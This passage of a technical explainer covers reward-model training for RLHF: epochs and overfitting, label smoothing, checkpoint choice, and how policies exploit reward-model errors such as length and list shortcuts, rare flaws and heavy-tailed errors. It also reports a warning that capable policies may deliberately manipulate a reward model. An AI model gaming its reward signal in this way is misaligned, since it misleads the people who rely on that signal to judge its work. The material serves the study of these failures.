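| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 70% |

Between the second row and the last, the loss falls by only 0.31 on each correctly ranked pair but rises by 1.84 on each incorrectly ranked pair. The average loss is lowest at a score gap of about 0.85, where the model's confidence matches its 70% accuracy. By the third row, the average loss is higher than 0.69, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score.

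Dividing all the scores by a fitted constant, as when correcting poor calibration, shows whether only their scale is wrong. In the last row, dividing by 3.5 brings the loss back to 0.61. If the rescaled loss is still above its earlier minimum, the model has also become worse at ordering the pairs or at telling clear pairs from close ones.

Other neural networks show the same pattern. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) reports that the test loss of image classifiers rose significantly towards the end of training, and that the loss on misclassified images rose with it.

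### Why one epoch became the norm

OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT overfitted in a single epoch when the developers shuffled all the pairs of responses into one dataset, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses give 36 pairs. Each of the nine responses appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on it in eight separate updates.

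To reduce overfitting, the developers put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch element and averaged their losses. The reward model then had to process each response only once, and validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, averaging also keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

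Meta trained Llama 2's reward models for one epoch after finding in earlier experiments that longer training could lead to overfitting. Anthropic typically did the same with its 2022 models. During a single epoch, every step uses new pairs, so the accuracy curve also gives a rough idea of how much more data would help.

The one-epoch rule is still common, but it has exceptions. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley–Terry reward models for one epoch because they are "known to overfit" beyond that, but it trained its generative reward models for three. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one epoch common practice but cites several recent papers with strong results from two or more. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) trained its image-and-text reward model for two epochs in each of two stages.

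The best number of epochs depends partly on how many parameters the team trains. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The validation loss levelled off during the second epoch, so the researchers trained for two. When they trained all the parameters, which carries a greater risk of overfitting, they stopped after one. But a second epoch doesn't always help with LoRA. Verhoeven and colleagues also used it, and their held-out results were best after one epoch.

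The right number of epochs also depends on the size of the dataset. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) collected feedback on only 2,835 training examples, trained its preference-based reward model for 30 epochs, and kept the checkpoint with the best pairwise accuracy on development data. One epoch on Meta's 1.4 million comparisons covers about 500 times as many examples as one epoch on that dataset.

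Held-out accuracy does not always fall when training continues. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports training until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate experiment, accuracy had not dropped significantly after five epochs. One epoch is therefore a sensible default, but a team that has the compute for a longer run should check the curves on its own data.

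### Pairs with only one label

Longer training can do damage partly because the usual loss has no natural stopping point for a pair with a single label. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the first response has a 73% chance of winning each comparison.

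Out of the 1,000 comparisons, the first response wins about 731 and loses about 269. Wins push the score gap up and losses push it down, and the two balance at $\log(731/269) = 1.0$, which is the true gap. The single comparison with the third response has no opposite result to balance it. Whichever response wins, widening the gap in the winner's favour always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The third response has a 27% chance of winning. If it does, a fully trained reward model will score it infinitely far above the best response, and a policy optimised without restraint will produce it.

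Stopping early avoids this. Zhu and colleagues prove that one gradient step, starting from equal scores, makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Even if the third response wins its only comparison, that difference is 461 for the first response, −462 for the second and 1 for the third, so the best response still scores highest. This helps explain why one or two epochs work well, but the proof assumes that each response has an independent score, and it covers only one gradient step, while an epoch contains many.

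In real preference data, most pairs have only one label. A neural network partly compensates for this because it uses the same parameters for all responses, so many similar pairs can act like repeated comparisons. Overfitting should be most harmful for unusual pairs, where the model has little to learn from except the label.

Verhoeven and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the pairs reward models memorise are not mostly difficult or mislabelled. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out for five. Then they compared the probability that the two groups gave to the user's choice. A large difference means that the prediction depends on having seen that pair.

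The difference was often large where users had strongly preferred one response. These pairs should be easy, but the models became much more confident about them only after training on them. The researchers explain that widening the gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the training loss. The PRISM models' loss included the strength of preference, which may have contributed to the effect, but the COMMUNITY models' loss didn't, and they showed the effect too. The models also had to memorise pairs that went against their general habits, such as ones where the user preferred a refusal or a very short answer.

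### Softening the labels during training

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed labels with soft labels that change as the model trains. Let $d$ be the score of the annotator's choice minus the score of the other response, and let $y$ be the pair's label, which starts at 1. Each epoch has three steps:

1. Train the reward model to minimise $-\big[y\log\sigma(d) + (1-y)\log\sigma(-d)\big]$, averaged over the pairs.
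2. Use the updated model to compute $\sigma(d)$, its predicted probability of the annotator's choice.
3. Replace $y$ with $(1-\beta)\,y + \beta\,\sigma(d)$ and start the next epoch.

Here $\beta$ sets how fast the labels change and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Zhu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.7$ for language models. The table shows the first label update at that value for three pairs.

| Predicted probability of the annotator's choice | New label | Gap that minimises the new loss |
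|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.2 |

With the original labels, the loss would keep increasing all three gaps. After the update, each gap has a finite target, and the target for the third pair slightly favours the response the annotator rejected. This helps if the annotator made a mistake, but weakens a correct label if the model is wrong.

The method still requires stopping training, because its updates settle only when every label is one half and all scores are equal, at which point the reward model has lost everything it learned. Before that point, the method works if scores move much faster than labels for frequently compared responses, and labels move faster than scores for rarely compared ones. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to restore the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because a bad set of labels could hurt the model.

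One test of iterative data smoothing used prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A reward model with 6 billion parameters relabelled the pairs and also served as the gold reward. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit these labels after one or two epochs of ordinary training, while with iterative data smoothing the held-out loss kept falling until it levelled off.

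For each method, a small policy was optimised with PPO against the reward model with the lowest validation loss. Overoptimisation appeared within a few thousand steps with ordinary training, while the gold reward kept growing with smoothing. On a second dataset of summaries, ordinary training didn't reduce test accuracy nearly as much. The differences in loss and accuracy between the methods were small there, but the policies' gold rewards still differed significantly.

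These results are encouraging, but the experimental conditions favoured the method. The gold model's labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, so their errors were random, as the theory assumes. Human annotators also share biases, and a reward model that has learned one will carry it into the softened labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in preference data may contribute to both overfitting and overoptimisation.

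Simpler methods can limit the gaps. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) adds a fraction of a win and a loss to every matchup in a classical Bradley–Terry model. In the example with three responses, adding half a win and half a loss reduces the infinite gap to $\log(1.5/0.5) = 1.1$, while the gap based on 1,000 comparisons hardly changes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss, which limits the gap as the predicted preference approaches certainty. The paper describes reward model overfitting, which it calls "over-optimization".

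Limiting the gaps doesn't stop a reward model from relying on superficial wording. *reWordBench* (2025) addresses this by training reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The resulting models were also more robust to kinds of changes they hadn't been trained on, and using them for alignment led to better outputs.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A team can stop training once held-out accuracy has failed to improve for a set number of checks, or it can finish the run and pick the best checkpoint afterwards. *Don't stop me now* (2026) calls these patience-based early stopping and post-hoc selection. Reward model training is usually short, so finishing the run is often practical, and doing so avoids stopping because of a random dip. Checkpoints need to be frequent enough to catch the best point within an epoch. The *RLBFF* team saved one every 50 steps.

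Held-out loss may be lowest at one checkpoint and accuracy highest at another. Evidence from models that write responses suggests that loss alone can be misleading. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40–120% on the harder tasks, yet the judged quality of the responses held steady or improved. Loss matters more for a reward model, because policy-gradient training uses the size of its scores directly. But choosing by calibration alone can also lead to a less accurate checkpoint. In the image-classification experiments, the checkpoint with the best validation calibration had a significantly higher test error.

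A practical rule is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss among those whose accuracy a paired test can't distinguish from the best. If a later checkpoint is clearly more accurate but has a higher loss, the team can rescale its scores and use it instead. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy matters more, and the loss can break ties. Like any other tuning, this choice should use only the development set.

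The learning rate complicates the choice of checkpoint because it usually falls during a run. A checkpoint from the middle of a three-epoch run has trained at higher learning rates than the final checkpoint of a shorter run. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* therefore used a separate run with a full learning-rate schedule for each number of epochs. A team that finds its best checkpoint halfway through can rerun the training with the schedule ending there and compare the two checkpoints.

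Small differences in held-out loss don't predict which reward model will be overoptimised. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes several 44-million-parameter reward models that were trained for five epochs and ended up with similar validation losses. Optimising against the model with the highest loss didn't lead to overoptimisation, but optimising against others with lower losses did.

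Choosing a checkpoint this way can catch only errors that show up on data resembling the training data. The responses in PRISM come from 21 language models, and reward models trained on it learned to favour the style of particular ones. An ordinary held-out split contains responses from the same 21 models, so this bias can raise held-out accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from certain models. InstructGPT's developers similarly split their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators in the training groups and 69.6% for held-out annotators.

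## Why a reward model that passes the held-out test can fail during policy optimisation

Held-out accuracy averages a reward model's mistakes over a fixed set of responses, so mistakes on a rare kind of response hardly affect it. But policy optimisation makes the highest-scoring responses more common, and these include both excellent responses and ones that the reward model overrates. The overrated responses matter more as optimisation continues.

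### A flaw in one response out of a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has a certain flaw, such as an invented citation, and the reward model scores any response with the flaw above any response without it. A held-out set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 responses, so about two will have the flaw, almost always in different pairs. Even if the reward model gets both pairs wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, well within the standard error of about 1.5 points. The set also has a 14% chance of containing no flawed responses.

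Holding out more pairs doesn't solve this. In a set of 100,000 pairs, about 200 would contain the flaw, but accuracy would still fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. To detect the flaw, the team would have to know about it already and calculate accuracy separately for those pairs.

Best-of-n sampling returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the $n$ draws has the flaw, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

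| Responses drawn per prompt | Prompts that get a flawed response | KL divergence (standard formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 nats |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 nats |

A smaller bonus is enough in reinforcement learning. In the ideal solution with a KL penalty, a bonus of $b$ multiplies the odds of a flawed response by $e^{b/\beta}$, if flawed and ordinary responses otherwise score alike. The odds start at 1 to 999, so half of all responses have the flaw once $b$ reaches $\beta\log 999$, or about $6.9\beta$. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used $\beta = 0.05$ in its main runs, which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. At that setting, a bonus of 0.35 puts the flaw in half the responses, and a bonus of 0.7 puts it in 99.9% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry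 model, a gap of 0.35 means only that annotators would choose the flawed response 59% of the time, so the bias needn't look extreme on any single pair. Real runs move towards the ideal solution without reaching it.

### When low error guarantees a good policy

Regret is how much less gold reward a trained policy gets than the best available policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites a paper by Fluri and colleagues subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A simplified argument for a single prompt, which is not theirs, shows what such a guarantee would depend on.

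Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the reward model's error over the test distribution, and let $m$ be the probability of the least likely response in that distribution. An optimised policy gives the response $\hat y$ that the reward model scores highest, instead of the truly best response $y^*$. For the reward model to put $\hat y$ on top, its errors on these two responses must together be at least as large as the difference in their gold rewards. Each of the two counts for at least $m$ in the average, so

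$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \text{error}(\hat y) + \text{error}(y^*) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

A low enough error therefore does guarantee low regret, on the condition that the test distribution gives every possible response a reasonable probability.

Without that condition, the guarantee fails. Let $L$ be the gap in gold reward between the best and worst responses, and let $m$ be the probability of the worst response. A reward model could score every other response perfectly and overrate the worst one by slightly more than $L$. Its average error would be only about $mL$, yet the optimised policy would always give the worst response. So for any average error above zero, a reward model with that error can produce the worst possible policy if the worst response is rare enough.

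With language models, some responses are always so rare that the bound $\varepsilon/m$ is useless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put the number of possible sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) at more than $10^{2000}$, so at least one must have a probability below $10^{-2000}$.

A KL penalty helps with the rarest responses. If the test responses come from the starting policy, moving all the probability to a response that started at $m$ produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/m)$ nats. This is about 4,600 nats for a starting probability of $10^{-2000}$, which is too large under any sensible penalty, but only 6.9 nats for a flaw in one response out of 1,000. Moderately rare flaws are the dangerous ones, because they are too rare to affect accuracy but common enough for a policy to reach.

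### Selecting on random noise

Even a reward model with no particular flaw overstates a policy's improvement when the policy optimises against it, because its highest scores go partly to responses it overrates by chance. Wen and colleagues call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They model the proxy reward as the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, and ask how much of the gain in proxy reward is real at a given accuracy.

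Wen and colleagues express the accuracy as an integral that they describe as too complex to solve analytically, so they solve it numerically. The integral does have a closed form, which their paper doesn't give. Take two random responses to one prompt. Their gold rewards differ by some amount $G$ and their noise by some amount $N$, and the reward model ranks the pair correctly if $G$ and $G+N$ have the same sign. Divide each difference by its standard deviation and plot the two results as a point on a plane. Because both are independent standard normal variables, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The reward model is wrong when the direction falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\pi/2 - \arctan(\sigma_{\text{gold}}/\sigma_{\text{noise}})$. Dividing the total angle of the wedges by the full circle, $2\pi$, gives the error rate, so

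$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Numerical integration of the original expression agrees with this formula. Both give 75% when the noise has the same spread as the gold reward, and 64.8% when the noise is twice as wide.

Gao and colleagues prove that in this model the real share of any proxy gain is $\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2/(\sigma_{\text{gold}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$. Substituting the accuracy formula turns this into

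$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12)\big).$$

The table applies both formulas to best-of-1,000 sampling, where the selected sample's proxy score averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The last two columns are in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Accuracy against the gold reward | Real share of the proxy gain | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward |
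|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 65% | 21% | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 35% | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 50% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 65% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.4 | 3.1 |

At 65% accuracy, almost four-fifths of the apparent improvement is luck. But the gold reward still rises by 1.5 standard deviations, which is 45% of the rise a perfect reward model would achieve with the same number of draws.

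The accuracy in these formulas is agreement with the gold reward, not with noisy labels. In the earlier example, labels are right 75% of the time and a measured accuracy of 65% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%, so the real share is 65%, not the 21% you would get from the measured accuracy. The real share also assumes that the proxy and gold rewards are on the same scale. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by a constant changes the proxy gain but not the gold gain from best-of-n, so the last column is more dependable.

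Noise of this kind can slow the improvement but never reverse it, because the gold reward in this model always rises with the proxy reward, as Gao and colleagues point out. Their own gold rewards eventually fell, so some other kind of error must have been involved. Some of the reward models that Wen and colleagues tested also departed from the expected curve.

### Extreme errors and errors that depend on quality

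The formulas also fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average proxy reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that gives responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains just as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of more than 110 nats.

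A policy can earn a much higher proxy reward while nearly all its responses stay the same, so the gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". They find the same problem when a team keeps only responses above a proxy threshold. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average gold reward of the selected responses falls back to its starting value as the threshold rises. The share of the proxy gain that reflects a gain in gold reward goes to zero whatever the held-out accuracy, which counts an enormous error on a pair the same as a tiny one.

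There is little evidence that current reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored random strings of tokens with two open reward models. They also used one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts sampled from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A policy that gave the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both models are old and fairly small.

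Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward rise without limit if the errors and the gold reward are independent, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit. They suggest that the gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the errors there depended on quality.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how optimisation can fail even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. The gold reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with standard deviation 2, and all other responses get their exact gold reward. Keeping only the responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average gold reward of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 0.34, because most scores that high come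 from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit for very high thresholds. The limit is 1, since the best mediocre responses need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but with either limit, raising the threshold fails to select the excellent responses.

### Shortcuts that also work on held-out pairs

Many errors that depend on the kind of response come from shortcuts, which are features that correlate with quality in the training data but don't themselves make a response better. Length is the usual example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many preferences from length alone. Held-out pairs from the same source have the same pattern, so relying on length raises held-out accuracy too. The shortcut stops working once the policy makes answers longer without making them more informative, or makes them longer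 than any answer in the data. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models for a bias towards length. They asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then compared how often the reward model and a separate group of people preferred the edited version. The table gives the results for the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model.

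| Effect of the edit on length | Reward model scored the edit higher | People preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% |

The paper's main text gives a slightly lower figure, 62.6%, for the reward model on shorter edits. A team that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the reward model was nearly as good as a person. The averages imply that about three-quarters of the edits made the summary longer, which hid most of the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. A policy that learns to write longer summaries benefits from this bias on every prompt.

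The researchers also found odder shortcuts. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, their smaller reward model scored about two-thirds of the reference summaries higher when they added "What should I do?" to the end. The people who posted there weren't asking for advice, but the sentence presumably suits many other Reddit posts.

Policy optimisation can greatly amplify a shortcut. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies against five reward models for a helpful-assistant task. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with three of the reward models, the share rose to about 50%. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, so a team looking for features that separate the two would probably have missed this one.

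The two summarisation tasks led to opposite changes in length. The Reddit summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more of the post. When the policy trained against an average of five reward models, its summaries became twice as long, and the longest stretch they shared with the post also doubled. For news summaries, where the reward models scored factual consistency, the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to get something wrong.

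Combining several reward models helped but didn't remove these shortcuts, because all the models had learned them. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on building one reward model from several specialised parts, still lists systematic biases as a weakness of single reward models.

### Reward models with the same accuracy

Two reward models can also have the same accuracy but different errors. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, had an average held-out accuracy of 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on the assistant task (standard deviation 0.6 points).

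Despite these near-identical accuracies, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each chose the best of 16 responses. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen response clearly lower than the model that chose it did. Those from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores, which suggests that they shared many of its errors. The disagreements grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and larger reward models still disagreed.

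Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, which means that the training data determine how a model behaves on similar data but not on other data. Two reward models might both learn to score accurate answers above inaccurate ones, yet give very different scores to an answer with forty bullet points. If no held-out pair contains such an answer, held-out accuracy can't show which model a policy will exploit.

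Gao and colleagues expected that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They found weak evidence for this in the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling. This conflicts less than it appears to with the finding of Eisenstein and colleagues, because Gao and colleagues compared reward models over a wide range of losses and averaged most of their points over several random seeds, which would hide the differences between seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues studied. A large improvement in held-out performance probably makes a reward model more robust on average, but when two candidates perform almost equally well, chance can easily matter more than the small difference in their held-out performance.

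### Shifts in prompts and in responses

During policy training, the prompts can stay the same while the responses change, and reward models seem to handle new responses less well than new prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took an open reward model and English preference pairs like those in its training data. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

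| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. This is probably because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the better one without using much information from the prompt. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than the reward model's confidence, which made the model overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the text was close to nonsense. The moderate case is more worrying for RLHF, because a policy under a KL penalty tends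 to move a moderate distance from its starting point.

The study covers one small reward model, and the researchers say that random word changes don't represent any real shift. Translation also changes responses without regard to their scores, while optimisation favours changes that raise them. The drop from 72% to 66% could therefore greatly understate the loss of accuracy for a policy that has trained against the reward model for thousands of steps.

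### Overoptimisation judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a series of summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for the policy's summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

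The policies whose summaries got worse had moved much further from their starting point than a careful team would normally allow. One had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the paper's two final policies. Even so, the result shows that a reward model that improves summaries while the policy is near its starting point can make them worse once the policy has moved far enough away.

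Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an automatic score based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by reward model. A better proxy thus allows more optimisation before quality declines, but accuracy doesn't directly measure how much it allows.

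### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Human judgements are too expensive for measuring such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, kept 10% of the pairs for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no explicit KL penalty to limit how far the policy drifted from its starting point.

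Simple formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold reward well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the starting gold reward set to zero, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points.

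| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
| KL at that distance, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling is limited in practice by the number of draws, so with a reward model like this one it is unlikely to make a policy worse than it was at the start, although it can easily waste computing time past the peak.

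Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies that the gold reward rises infinitely steeply.

Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in the early, roughly linear part of the curve to selection on noise. They think the later decline comes mainly from the reward model failing on responses unlike its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a higher peak, and the improvement with size was smooth enough to predict.

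More preference data also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, while training for four epochs instead of one made no difference to it.

The size of the policy had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and they warn that more capable future policies may deliberately manipulate a reward model, in which case the curves might no longer apply.

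Because the experiments use a gold model, they don't capture cases where human labels differ from what people want, such as when annotators choose an answer that only looks correct. The real decline could therefore begin earlier than the formulas suggest. A team also can't estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from its held-out pairs, because fitting them requires trusted scores for responses from policies at several distances from the initial policy.

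## How well held-out accuracy predicts the trained policy

In the Llama 2 report, Touvron and colleagues called reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final performance of their chat model. They argued that a better reward model translates directly into a better policy if everything else is equal. That condition rarely holds when a team retrains a reward model, because the team usually also changes its base model, data or training length. Several groups have since tested the claim by optimising policies against many reward models and comparing the policies' performance with the reward models' accuracies.

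### Reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen and colleagues came closest to keeping everything else equal. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy combinations. They measured accuracy on RewardBench's preference pairs, then optimised the original Llama 3 model on the benchmark's 2,733 distinct prompts, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty.

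They measured each policy by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. If the gold reward starts at 1.0, and training raises it to 3.0 with the gold reward model and 2.5 with the proxy, the share is 0.75.

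| How accuracy relates to the share of gain | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The Kendall correlation $\tau$ is easier to apply to a decision because, without ties, the two rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs. The more accurate of two randomly chosen proxies therefore leads to the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO. In the last row, a policy scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Choosing among nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average.

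Accuracy was thus clearly informative, but the conditions favoured it. The reward models shared a base model and training responses, and they were tested on the same prompts used to optimise the policies. Even so, proxies with similar accuracies led to policies with quite different shares of gain.

The correlation also depended on how Wen and colleagues built the test set. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. When they fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators' mistakes, extra responses per prompt still helped somewhat under best-of-n, though the gains shrank quickly, but gave no significant advantage under PPO.

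How well accuracy predicted the policy's performance also depended on the quality of the test responses. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n had a middling response preferred over a poor one, while those for PPO had a very good response preferred over a middling one. PPO changes the policy more, so its reward model has to rank more high-quality responses against each other. Calibration error was barely predictive, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is unsurprising for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

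### Moderate accuracy and the accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models led to better policies in their experiments than the most accurate ones did. They used a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples, and trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The policies were small, medium and large versions of T5, an older family of language models. They stopped PPO training if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed a threshold.

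The weak point is the judges. Chen and colleagues evaluated the final policies with three other reward models, which they describe as highly accurate.

| Task | Accuracy of the reward models under test | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best reward models tested. A judge that is wrong on 30% of its test examples may easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order, and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove any systematic bias.

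Picking the best policy from a large set also favours moderately accurate reward models, because there are more of them. Suppose 20 reward models lead to equally good policies and a noisy judge picks a winner. The most accurate reward model will win only one time in 20, and most of the other winners will have moderate accuracy.

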